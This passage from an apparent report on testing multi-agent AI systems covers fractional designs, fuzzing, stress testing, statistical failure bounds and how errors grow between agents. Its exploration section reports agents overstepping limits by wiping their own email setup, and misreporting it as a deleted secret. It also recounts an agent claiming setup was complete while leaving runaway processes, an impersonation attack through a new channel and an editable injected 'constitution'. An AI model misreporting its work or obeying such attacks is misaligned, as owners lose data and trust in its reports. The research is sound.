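| 1 | 1 | 1 | 37 |

The runs with handwritten letters average 20.5 wrong payments per thousand and the runs without them average 5.5, so handwriting seems to add 15. The whole effect comes from the interaction between the form and the queue, but nobody could tell from these four runs which explanation is right.

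Haugen, Kokkula and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of Detrimental Weak Emergent Behavior Considering Operational Factors*, used fractional designs to look for harmful emergent behaviour in an autonomous rescue vessel. In a simulator belonging to the Norwegian company Kongsberg, the vessel had to find a boat in distress. The researchers began with twelve factors, including wind speed, visibility and camera resolution. They gave each factor two values and ran 16 of the 4,096 possible combinations. Six of the factors appeared to matter. The researchers were reassured that the separate effects explained 93% of the variation, but this is weaker support than it looks, because fitting twelve effects to 16 results would explain about 80% of the variation in pure noise on average.

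The researchers then varied six factors describing the sea and the lost boat, using five values for each, and made 25 runs with each of two camera settings. The vessel missed the boat in one run with the low-resolution camera and in seven with the high-resolution camera. Eight more runs around a suspicious combination of values for the high-resolution camera produced six misses. The method took 259 tests in total, and the researchers calculate that full factorial designs would have taken 52,315. They also report that changing one factor at a time from the default conditions would have found none of the harmful combinations.

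The researchers had chosen small designs because they assumed that interactions among three or more factors were probably unimportant. Their short experiment found the dangerous area but did not explain it. When they ran all 64 combinations around the suspicious point, they found 40 misses, and the regression did show interactions among three or more factors.

The low-resolution camera's failures show another limit. After finding a miss, the researchers tested points closer and closer to it. The vessel found the boat in every run when they shifted the factors by 0.16% of their ranges, and in none when the shift was 0.08%. A grid of test points would hit such a small failure region only by luck, and the region might also be a quirk of the simulator.

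Tests of a multi-agent system should include the way the agents are connected as one of the factors they vary. In *MAESTRO*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran twelve multi-agent systems repeatedly with different models and tools. The architecture often affected cost, accuracy and the similarity of repeated runs more than the model or the tools did. An experiment that varied only the model could therefore miss the most influential factor.

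### Letting a program search

In fuzzing, a program generates many altered inputs and runs the system on each one. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps the inputs that made the system do something new and alters those further, so it gradually triggers behaviour that random inputs rarely would. For ordinary software, "something new" usually means a line or branch of code that has not run before. Code coverage is a poor measure of new behaviour in agents, because the same few lines of code send every message, whatever it contains.

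*FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a fuzzer for multi-agent systems and two new coverage measures. A language model reads the system's code and prompts and writes a specification of what each agent should do, which tools it should use, when it should speak, and how the run should end. The model also lists behaviours for the fuzzer to reach, including some undesirable ones, such as an agent that keeps talking after the work is finished. Intra-agent coverage is the share of the listed behaviours that have occurred in at least one run. Inter-agent coverage is the share of permitted speaking orders that have occurred. In a system that makes short videos, for example, a voice actor and a graphic designer may work in either order between the script writer and the director, which gives two orders to cover.

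In each round, FLARE picks a starting case, may switch one agent to another model, change its randomness setting or rearrange the order of the agents, and then runs the system. If coverage rises, FLARE becomes more likely to choose that case and that kind of change again. It doesn't change the task's wording, because the specification might not fit a different task. At the end, one language model compares the logs with the specification, and a second reviews the first model's findings.

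Hui and colleagues tried FLARE on 16 small applications of between 80 and 550 lines of code. It reported 61 failures, only five of which were crashes. In 25 cases an agent did its task wrongly, for example by analysing property listings in Milan instead of Rome. Another 16 failures involved tools, 11 involved runs that ended too early or too late, and in four an agent spoke out of turn. In the video system, the director could never end the run because a setting prevented any agent from speaking twice in a row. Three older fuzzers each found between two and six crashes and no other failures.

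This comparison does not establish that FLARE searches better. One of the older fuzzers reached 90% intra-agent coverage, about the same as FLARE's 91%. It could recognise only crashes as failures, so it would have missed the Milan listings even if a run had produced them. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 3 Pro inside FLARE, the number of failures other than crashes rose from 56 to 67, although both coverage measures fell. The count evidently depends a good deal on the model doing the judging. People checked the specifications and found 61 of 64 parts correct, but the paper describes no such check of the reported failures.

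The coverage figures also depend on a list that a language model wrote, so a fuzzer could reach 100% without ever triggering a behaviour missing from the list.

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely path to a failure instead of for new behaviour. Engineers developed it for ACAS X, a family of systems that tell pilots how to avoid a mid-air collision, and researchers have since applied it to simulated driverless cars. The tester needs a simulator, a definition of failure and a probability for each disturbance, such as a pilot responding late. A search algorithm, often reinforcement learning, chooses disturbances x₁ to xₙ step by step. Among the sequences that end in failure, it looks for the one with the highest value of

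log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(xₙ)

where each probability takes account of what has already happened. Adding the logarithms gives the same ranking as multiplying the probabilities.

For the insurer, the failure could be a valid claim that stays unpaid past the promised date. Suppose a storm that would cause this has a 1% chance of arriving in a given week. Three ordinary events might also cause it if they fall in the same week: a reviewer on leave (40%), a retrained classifier (25%) and a public holiday (20%). If they are independent, the chance of all three is 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.2, or 2%. The search would favour this combination over the storm, and a team preparing for storms might never have considered the combination.

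The result is only as good as the simulator and the probabilities. A team can estimate how often reviewers take leave, but it has no obvious way to estimate how likely a customer's letter is to contain a particular misleading sentence. A search for the most likely path may also keep finding slight variations of one failure and miss a different one that is almost as likely.

### Exploring without a script

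Some surprises involve factors, behaviours or disturbances that nobody listed. Testers can look for these by using a running system freely and following up anything odd. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six language-model agents in any way they could think of. Each agent had a memory, an email account, access to a chat server and control of its own virtual machine, separate from the researchers' personal computers. The paper describes eleven cases, most of them failures, and five attempts that the agents resisted.

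One successful attack combined a false name with a new channel. A researcher changed his display name on the chat server to that of an agent's owner and asked for privileged actions. The agent detected that the account's permanent ID was different and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. The agent had no record there of the earlier attempt, accepted him as the owner and deleted the files that held its memory and instructions. Several people had failed to impersonate the owner before somebody found this method. A tester who had checked the false name only in the original channel would have concluded that the agent was safe.

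The researchers also made four attempts to trap agents in a loop. In one, an agent asked to watch its files for changes stopped after about three minutes. In another, the agent left two programs running in the background with nothing to end them, and reported that the setup was complete. The longest loop began when a researcher told two agents to reply to each other's messages with a thought and a follow-up question. The agents continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Without being asked, they also designed a protocol for coordinating agents.

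Unwanted behaviour also spreads from one agent to another. A researcher persuaded an agent to adopt a "constitution" stored in an online document that the researcher could still edit. He later added instructions, which the agent followed. The agent also sent the link, unprompted, to a second agent, which gave the researcher a way to influence that agent too.

Exploration of this kind shows that a failure can happen, but not how often, and Shapira and colleagues did not set out to estimate that. They did not record every unsuccessful attempt, so dividing eleven by sixteen would not give a failure rate. The agents' scheduled tasks often failed to start, and people prompted most of what the agents did, so the study may have missed behaviour that appears only when agents act alone for long periods. The agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced.

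AI agents can do some of the exploring. Shapira and colleagues mention Petri and Bloom, two tools that often use automated agents to draw out and detect unsafe behaviour. An automated tester can hold far more conversations than twenty researchers, but it may share blind spots with the agents it is testing, as two checkers built on similar models do.

Free exploration works well with the more systematic methods because it gives them new factors to test. For example, after the impersonation, a team could add "new channel" and "false name" to its covering array, then test every later version of the system with these factors in combination with all the others.

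### Recognising that something is wrong

A test can produce a failure without anyone noticing. Testers call whatever decides whether behaviour is correct an oracle, and the difficulty of finding one is the oracle problem. A crash is easy to recognise as a failure, and the insurer can work out the right amounts in advance for a fixed set of test claims. But the more freely a search generates new situations, the fewer of them have a known correct answer.

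One solution is to write rules that should hold in every situation. For example, the insurer should never pay twice for the same loss or approve a payment before it has fetched the policy. Richard and colleagues recommend rules about the order of events because they still apply when the agents' wording changes from run to run. The team can also compare two runs. Rewording a customer's letter without changing the claim should not change the payment, and lowering the policy limit should never increase it. A violation reveals a fault even if nobody knows the correct amount. NIST likewise reports that combinatorial methods can find a significant number of faults without a conventional oracle.

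The oracle should check what actually happened, because an agent's own report may be wrong. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher asked an agent to delete an email that contained a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone. Its owner found the message still in the mailbox on the email provider's website.

Teams increasingly ask a language model to read the trace and judge behaviour that no rule captures. Richard and colleagues review the evidence and consider these judges better suited to exploring and sorting results than to certifying a system. In the first benchmark of such judges with expert annotations, none did well on every type of task. Their verdicts can change when someone rewords the instructions without altering the meaning. In one study, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised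 the false positive rate by up to 90%.

People make mistakes too. Shapira and colleagues got the idea for their loop experiments after two agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly and the alarmed owner shut one down. It later turned out that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages, which anyone who read the whole trace would have seen.

Rules and judges also tend to miss violations of unstated requirements. If two customers with identical losses receive different amounts, each payment may look reasonable on its own and break no rule. The insurer could have experienced claims staff read the traces that a model judge flags, plus a random sample of the rest. The random sample is important because a judge that misses one kind of error will probably miss it every time.

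## How much does it prove when tests find no failure?

Suppose the insurer's team puts 300 different test claims through the whole system, experienced staff check every payment, and nobody finds a mistake. A system that makes mistakes could have produced this result. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in 300 runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. A system that fails once in 1,000 runs on average would have no failures 74% of the time, and one that fails once in 200 would have none 22% of the time.

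### The rule of three

Statisticians usually rule out only those failure rates at which a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance. The boundary lies where (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, 300 runs without a failure put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 1%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts designed to draw harmful answers from language models. If none of them succeeds, the bound is just under 0.6%. Weaker claims need fewer runs. *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates trained control policies, calculates that about 45 clean runs are enough to claim a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence.

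The probability that the rate is below 1% depends partly on what the team had reason to believe before the test, so the bound does not mean that this probability is 95%. A clean result also does not show that any failures exist. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the matching lower bound is zero.

One failure in the 300 runs would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%. To bring the bound back to 1%, the team would need 473 runs in total, with no further failures. If the team fixes the fault instead, the system has changed and the count of runs has to restart from zero.

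The bound also depends on the checkers detecting every failure. If they detect only 60%, the 1% bound covers only detectable failures, and the bound on all failures is 1% / 0.6, or about 1.7%. A language model that checks the decision agent's work could well miss 40% of failures, particularly if it tends to make the same errors as the agent.

Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should shift someone's opinion. If the choice is between a harm rate of 1% and one of 0.5%, 520 clean prompts favour the lower rate by a factor of nearly 14. If it is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is only 1.3, because either system would probably have passed. Harder tests can be far more informative. Kaur gives the example of an attack that succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. One failed attempt provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean ordinary prompts do when the choice is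 between 0.1% and 0.05%. The insurer's team could look for faults that separate a good version of its system from a bad one, although it could not use the results to estimate how often ordinary claims go wrong.

### Runs that resemble one another

Now suppose the 300 runs came from only 30 letters, with ten runs of each. If the decision agent handles a letter correctly once, it will probably do so again, so the later runs add less than the first. The formula that Kohli used for correlated votes also applies to correlated runs. It divides the number of runs by

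1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of runs in each group and ρ is the correlation between two runs in the same group. The variance of a group's average is larger by this factor than it would be if the runs were independent. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 5.5. The 300 runs then count roughly as 55, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 5.5%.

This adjustment is approximate, because the chance of seeing no failure depends on how failures cluster as well as on their correlation. If 15 letters each produce ten identical results and the runs of the other 15 are independent, the average correlation is 0.5, but the team effectively has 15 + 150 = 165 independent runs and a bound of 1.8%. Alternatively, good letters might never cause a failure and bad ones might cause one in half their runs, which also gives a correlation near 0.5. Ten runs would almost certainly expose a bad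 letter, so the team can be almost certain that none of its 30 letters was bad. Up to 10% of all letters could still be bad, which puts the bound on the failure rate at about 5%.

The team can't measure ρ when no test fails, because estimating the correlation between failures requires some failures. It can use a value from an earlier version of the system, or assume the worst and count 30 letters as 30 runs, which gives a bound of 10%. Running 300 different letters once each avoids most of the problem.

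### Kinds of failure that have not appeared yet

Tests of a large system usually find some failures, and the team then wants to know whether there are other kinds. Suppose 1,000 runs produce several kinds of failure, five of which appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next run will show a new kind is

(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of runs) = 5/1,000 = 0.5%

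This is because, if the runs are shuffled, the last one is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, and it shows a kind of failure absent from the other 999 only if it is one of the five single cases. The estimate doesn't measure how many kinds of failure remain unseen or how serious they are. It is also uncertain, since a second set of 1,000 runs could easily contain two single cases or ten. If a set has no single cases, the estimate is zero, which is too optimistic, and the rule of three is safer. Running the same letter repeatedly can also make the estimate too low, because a kind of failure that only that letter triggers may appear three times and no longer count as a single case.

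*STADS* (2018) applies the method to fuzzing. It treats each distinct program behaviour, such as a path through the code, as a species, and testing as a search for new species. A fuzzing campaign may run for a week without a crash and still have found a new path a few seconds ago. The estimated chance that the next input will reveal a new behaviour measures the remaining risk. Simpler measures, such as the number of inputs the latest discovery took, proved unreliable and generally overestimated that chance.

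The estimate assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the tests. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) therefore limits the estimate to an attacker whose resources and fuzzer are no better than the tester's, and recommends that a security certificate state this condition. A fuzzer that learns from its results, as FLARE does, keeps changing its inputs, so the assumption holds only roughly even before release. For the insurer, the 0.5% figure might hold for next week's ordinary letters, but it would not hold for letters from a fraudster who has studied what the decision agent accepts.

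### Why testing alone cannot establish very low rates

Under the rule of three, the number of tests needed grows quickly as the claimed failure rate falls. To claim that fewer than one payment in a million is wrong, the insurer would need three million runs without an error. If a claims handler took one minute to check each payment, checking them all would take 50,000 hours.

Flight systems must have far lower failure rates. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission. At that rate, one copy would fail on average once every 10¹⁰ hours or so, which is over a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait for a failure to 114 years, but budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

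Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement does not shorten testing enough. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to an experimental program whose failure rate per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% over six stages of debugging. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The exception is a system that receives inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. A system that receives one input a day needs only 1.3 years of testing if each test takes a tenth of a second.

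Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion through probabilities of belief. Suppose an observer starts out considering every failure rate equally credible and then watches the system run for a time t₀ without failure. The chance that it will run for a further time t without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

For an observer who starts without strong beliefs about a system's reliability, 1,000 hours without failure give a one in two chance of another 1,000 and a one in ten chance of another 9,000. To have even odds of a billion failure-free hours, that observer must first see a billion. Someone who can test for only 1,000 hours but wants even odds of a million must believe almost from the start that the system can run that long without failing.

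Such targets are defensible. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one-in-ten chance of at least one catastrophic failure over 30 years.

### What can be added to the test results

Engineers also have evidence besides tests, such as past success with similar systems or a proof that the design has certain properties. Littlewood and Strigini accept such evidence but find it weaker than people assume. If a company's method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects and nothing else is known, the probability of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is about 92%, far below the near-certainty that an aircraft needs. A proof covers a formal description of the product, and that description may not match the world. The insurer could prove that its payment service never pays the same claim number twice,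 and still pay a customer twice because the intake agent gave her reworded letter a new number.

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability… 20 years on*, deny that they ever set a fixed numerical limit on what a team can show, which depends on the system and the available evidence. By then, faster computers had made much longer simulated tests practical, but doubts about the test equipment and the method of judging results had become more important.

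Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to combine other evidence with a test record without overstating either. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, explain the method. Suppose design reviews and experience with earlier versions justify 75% confidence that at most one claim in 1,000 goes wrong, and the team can't defend any more detailed belief. It wants to claim that the rate is below 1%. The method considers every set of beliefs that fits the 75% statement and uses the one least favourable to the claim. This puts 75% of the probability on a rate of exactly 0.1% and 25% on a rate just above 1%. After n clean, independent runs, confidence in the claim is

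0.75 × 0.999ⁿ / (0.75 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.25 × 0.99ⁿ)

The team's confidence reaches 95% after 204 runs, about a third fewer than the rule of three requires. If the earlier evidence justified only 50% confidence, the team would need 326 runs.

Salako and Zhao then allow for doubt about independence and find that more clean runs can eventually lower confidence. Suppose the team moves 5 of the 25 percentage points to the possibility that all the runs pass or fail together, so that they nearly always all pass even though the true failure rate is just above 1%. Confidence now peaks at just over 90% after about 350 clean runs, then falls to 85% after 1,000 and 67% after 2,000. A system that fails once in 1,000 runs should have failed about twice by then, so a clean record increasingly suggests that the test claims are too easy or that the checkers are missing mistakes. In some cases, a few isolated failures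 justify more confidence than none. The insurer could address this doubt by planting some wrong payments and seeing whether the checkers find them.

Confidence would not fall in this way if the 75% referred to a system with no faults. It may be reasonable to hope that a nuclear reactor's simple protection software has none, but Salako and Zhao do not extend that hope to driverless cars, which rely on imperfect machine learning.

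The method also needs records that distinguish between types of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026) show in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that a log which records failures without their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. For a car's safety monitor, the types are unnecessary interventions and missed dangers. The insurer should likewise record overpayments separately from wrongly refused claims.

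The original argument still stands for the most extreme targets. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which applies the method to driverless cars, says the method "certainly does not solve" every problem of ultra-high reliability but can give enough confidence when requirements are less extreme. Most of the insurer's requirements are of that less extreme kind.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from smaller samples

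Since 2025, researchers have tried to learn more from each test by measuring how close the system came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability that a given query produces an unwanted answer, even if no such answer has appeared. They then use extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to forecast how likely the riskiest query in a much larger set is to produce one.

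The method converts each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and fits a straight line through the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are. Suppose the riskiest letter in 100 misleads the insurer's decision agent 0.1% of the time, and the riskiest in 1,000 does so 1% of the time. Because the line is straight, each tenfold increase in the number of letters multiplies −ln p by the same factor, here two-thirds. The forecast is therefore 4.6% for the riskiest letter in 10,000 and 13% for the riskiest in 100,000.

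Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close and 34% were too low. A simpler method that fits the whole distribution was too low 72% of the time. A factor of ten is still a wide margin for deciding whether to release a system. Most of these forecasts also concerned the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which takes less computation than the probability of any harmful answer. The largest deployments tested were about 1,000 times the size of the test set, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users start asking different things.

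In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) later applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic, to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. One cause they identify is a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model misbehave, a million test prompts will probably not include such a prompt, but ten billion prompts in use will include about a hundred. The line fitted to the test scores then reflects only the other prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst behaviour is easier to forecast. In a password game and a simple grid world, this training cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60, but those settings are much simpler than an insurer's claims.

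Small samples of extremes can also suggest patterns that aren't there. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Luca Zhou (2026) measured how heavy the tail of a model's toxicity scores was (how slowly extreme scores become rarer). In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to the model's inputs seemed to raise this measure by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. The pilot had used only the top 5% of scores, or 100 values per condition, and the fit had passed a standard test.

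*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to a given query. The researchers alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the copy, and weight each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to give it than the copy. With 500 samples they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, for which ordinary sampling would need tens of thousands of samples. The method measures the risk of a query the team already has, so it does not help with queries nobody has thought of.

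### When use differs from the test

All these calculations assume that the tests resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure applies to a product in a particular environment, and that nobody knows how to convert it into a figure for another environment. Richard and colleagues recommend limiting the claim to a stated range of conditions. The insurer could limit its 1% bound to typed letters from existing customers about ordinary damage, and send everything else to its reviewers.

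A team can also make its tests more realistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes OpenAI's method of testing a new model on real conversations that users had with earlier ones. Models suspected they were being tested about as rarely in these tests as in real use, but more often in traditional evaluations. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the method correctly predicted whether a type of error would become more or less common 92% of the time. But old conversations cannot include new uses, and Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, accepts that some failures will appear only once a model is exposed to the full range of real use, which is one reason to release a system in stages.

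Simple arithmetic shows why more tests of the old kind can't make up for this. Suppose the insurer starts selling a new flood policy, and 2% of letters are now of a kind that no test included. The 300 clean runs limit failures to 1% among the familiar letters, but every one of the new letters could fail. The upper bound on the overall rate is therefore

0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 100% ≈ 3%

With a million clean runs on the familiar letters, the first term would almost disappear, but the bound would still be 2%.

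## Do small differences grow when AI agents interact?

Customers can describe the same burst pipe in thousands of ways, and the insurer can test only a few. A good result for one wording is strong evidence about the others only if small differences in wording lead to small differences in payment. When agents exchange several messages about a claim, each exchange may shrink or enlarge a difference. Engineers call a steady state stable if the system returns to it after a small disturbance.

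### Two agents that are stable only when apart

Suppose the insurer lets the intake agent and the decision agent discuss the cost of a repair for several rounds. Let x and y be the amounts, in pounds, by which their estimates differ from the right figure. In each round, each agent keeps 0.6 of its own deviation and takes up 0.5 of the other's:

xₜ₊₁ = 0.6xₜ + 0.5yₜ

yₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ + 0.6yₜ

When an agent works alone, only 0.6 of its error carries over to the next round. An error of £100 falls to £60, then to £36, and is below £1 after ten rounds, so either agent would pass a test of whether it corrects its own errors.

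If both agents start £100 too high, each is 0.6 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 = £110 too high after one round and £121 too high after two. If one starts £100 too high and the other £100 too low, both errors shrink to £10 after one round. Each round multiplies both errors by the same factor, which is 1.1 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Mathematicians call such a pattern of errors an eigenvector and its factor an eigenvalue.

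Any other starting point is a mixture of the two patterns. If one agent's estimate is £100 too high and the other's is right, they have a shared deviation of £50 and opposite deviations of £50. The opposite part soon disappears, while the shared part grows by 10% a round. After ten rounds, both estimates are about £130 too high and almost identical, so a check for disagreement between the agents would not detect the problem.

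If each agent keeps a share a of its own deviation from the steady state and takes up a share b of the other's, the eigenvalues are a + b and a − b. The pair is stable if both lie between −1 and 1. With a = 0.6, the estimates settle when b is below 0.4 and drift away when it is higher. The same rule works for larger groups, but some eigenvalues may then be complex, and their absolute values must be below 1. For a non-linear system, engineers apply the rule to a linear approximation near the steady state, so it covers only small deviations. In the claims system, the policy limit would eventually stop the growth.

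The team can measure b by changing what one agent is told about the other's estimate and recording how far the first agent's own estimate moves. Testing either agent alone won't reveal b. Yang (2026) used this method in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, with opinions on a scale from 0 to 100. Among five models, the share of a change in a single neighbour's opinion that the model adopted ranged from 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.43 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

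These values did not hold in groups. When DeepSeek's neighbours were a group that argued in prose, its share fell to about 0.01. In discussions among six copies of the same model, the Claude and GPT-5.5 agents came close to agreement, although those models had moved least towards a single neighbour. The DeepSeek agents stayed far apart. The insurer should therefore measure b in discussions with the number of agents and kind of message it plans to use.

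### Corrections that arrive late

A checker can make a loop unstable if its corrections are large and delayed. Suppose the damage estimate has been £100 too high for some time, and a checker starts to remove 70% of the error each round, but works from the error two rounds earlier. The error falls to £30, then −£40, then −£110, because the checker is still correcting an overestimate that no longer exists. The error reaches −£131 before it starts to rise, and then peaks at +£156.

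Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, derives the stability limits for a linear model of this kind. In the example, the loop stays stable only if a correction based on the error two rounds earlier is less than about 62% of that error. With a delay of one round, the limit is 100%.

Evidence from language models is mixed. When a program corrected agents' numerical estimates, longer delays made the errors vary more for five of six models, but the analysis was exploratory. In a separate study using 400 factual questions, the models declined to answer so often that Itkin could not establish whether the delay made errors vary more or less. The insurer should give a checker the latest estimate or, if that is impossible, make the checker's corrections smaller.

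### Committees that reach different decisions

The Lyapunov exponent, λ, measures how quickly two nearly identical starts drift apart. If δ(0) is the difference between them at the start and δ(t) is the difference after t rounds, then

|δ(t)| ≈ |δ(0)|e^(λt)

A positive exponent λ means that two runs separate, and a negative one means that they come together. For the invented pair of agents, λ is ln 1.1, or about 0.095 per round, so the difference between two runs doubles about every seven rounds (ln 2 / λ).

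*Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, March 2026) applied this idea to committees of five language-model agents. Each committee discussed a policy question for 20 rounds and then chose one of three options. The 12 questions covered immigration, health, income, climate, speech and AI governance. In every round, each agent wrote an argument and stated how strongly it preferred each option. The researchers averaged these preferences within each committee, then calculated D(t), the average distance between the committee averages for all pairs of runs in round t. Their exponent is the slope of a straight line fitted to ln D(t) from round 3 to round 20.

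The researchers first removed all randomness by running a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with fixed settings on a single graphics processor. Exact reruns produced identical text. They then gave the committee 20 versions of each scenario: the original, ten rewordings and nine versions with only the formatting changed. People had checked that every version kept the same facts, numbers and options. Runs that started from different versions diverged in nearly all the scenarios, and the final decision often changed.

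Wording still affected some decisions when the same agents gave a single judgement without seeing each other's arguments, but usually fewer than after discussion. The difference was clearest in the scenarios where decisions had been most fragile, and it did not appear in every setting. The effect on a single agent can also be large. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) varied only surface details of a scenario about an agent that trades shares, and one model's verdicts (Mistral Small 3.2) had a spread of 71 percentage points across the versions. A team that tests only the whole committee could therefore blame the discussion for a weakness that each agent already had.

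Shimao and colleagues also ran committees on commercial models. The runs differed even when they used the same text every time and set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. The results below come from one health scenario, with about 20 runs for each type of committee. The last column is calculated from the exponents.

| Committee | Exponent per round | Growth in distance between runs, rounds 3 to 20 |
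|---|---|---|
| One model, no assigned roles | 0.0221 | 1.5 times |
| One model, assigned roles | 0.0541 | 2.5 times |
| Mixed models, no assigned roles | 0.0947 | 5.0 times |
| Mixed models, assigned roles | 0.0519 | 2.4 times |

At the lowest exponent, the distance between runs would take about 31 rounds to double, which is longer than the meeting lasts. At the highest exponent, it doubles in about seven rounds, almost exactly as fast as for the invented pair. Assigning roles and mixing models each raised the exponent, but doing both raised it less than mixing models alone. In the committee of one model with roles, removing the chair's instructions reduced the exponent more than removing any other role's instructions.

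Even with fivefold growth, a difference of 0.001 in round 3 would be only 0.005 in round 20. Changed decisions therefore probably occurred where the runs already differed noticeably after a few rounds or where two options were nearly tied.

Differences grew less when agents had a shorter memory, though some divergence remained. Agents normally saw the last 15 arguments. Cutting this to three lowered the exponent in all four scenarios tested, and cutting it to one did so in both scenarios where that was tested. This suggests that differences grow partly because agents keep rereading and reusing old arguments. The study did not measure whether the decisions became better or worse, so a team that shortens its agents' memory should check accuracy as well as stability.

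### Nearly tied words

A language model scores every possible next token and, with randomness switched off, writes the one with the highest score. Suppose "sudden" scores slightly higher than "gradual" in the intake agent's description of a leak. A very small change inside the model could reverse their order, and the decision agent would then read about a gradual leak, which the policy may not cover.

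Shimao and Khern-am-nuai tested this mechanism in November 2026 in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*. They replayed a five-agent discussion of health financing exactly, then altered the model's internal activity once, at a chosen token. They compared alterations made where the two best tokens had close scores with alterations made where the best token had a clear lead. A trial counted as a branch if the text changed within the next ten tokens.

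The text branched in 604 of 5,120 trials at close choices and in none of 2,560 trials at clear ones. One in eight trials in each group had no alteration, as a check on the replay. Excluding those, the rate at close choices was about 13.5%. In another set of trials, changes that narrowed the gap between the two best tokens caused a branch 43% of the time, compared with 2.5% for changes of the same size that widened it.

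Most branches may not affect the outcome. The researchers continued 15 of them to the end of the discussion. The text remained different in all 15, but only four branches changed the agents' preferences or the decision, and three of those changed the final decision. The researchers had selected these branches, so three in 15 doesn't estimate how often a changed word alters a decision in general.

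The experiment used small open models, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion and 3 billion parameters, and the discussions that ran to the end used only the larger one. Some of the alterations were as large as the internal activity they changed, so the trials do not represent ordinary computing noise. The study also had no comparable test of an agent writing alone. Such an agent rereads its own words too, and a changed token might redirect it just as often. The results show one way a tiny difference can reach a committee's decision, but they do not isolate any effect of the committee itself.

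### Discussions that settle

Other experiments find that agents' opinions converge. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, had groups of 20 agents discuss topics such as Bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds. They compared the results with a classical model in which each agent repeatedly replaces its opinion with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours'. The weights add up to 1, so the largest eigenvalue is exactly 1, and an opinion that everyone shares neither grows nor fades. The next largest in absolute value, λ₂, determines how quickly disagreement halves:

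halving time = ln 2 / (−ln|λ₂|)

If λ₂ is 0.8, disagreement halves about every three rounds. The measured times closely matched this formula. The model was much worse at predicting which opinion a group would settle on. Its predictions of whether agents would end up for, neutral or against were correct 32% of the time, no better than guessing. The topic mattered more than the starting opinions, and some groups that began mostly in favour of Bitcoin ended up against it.

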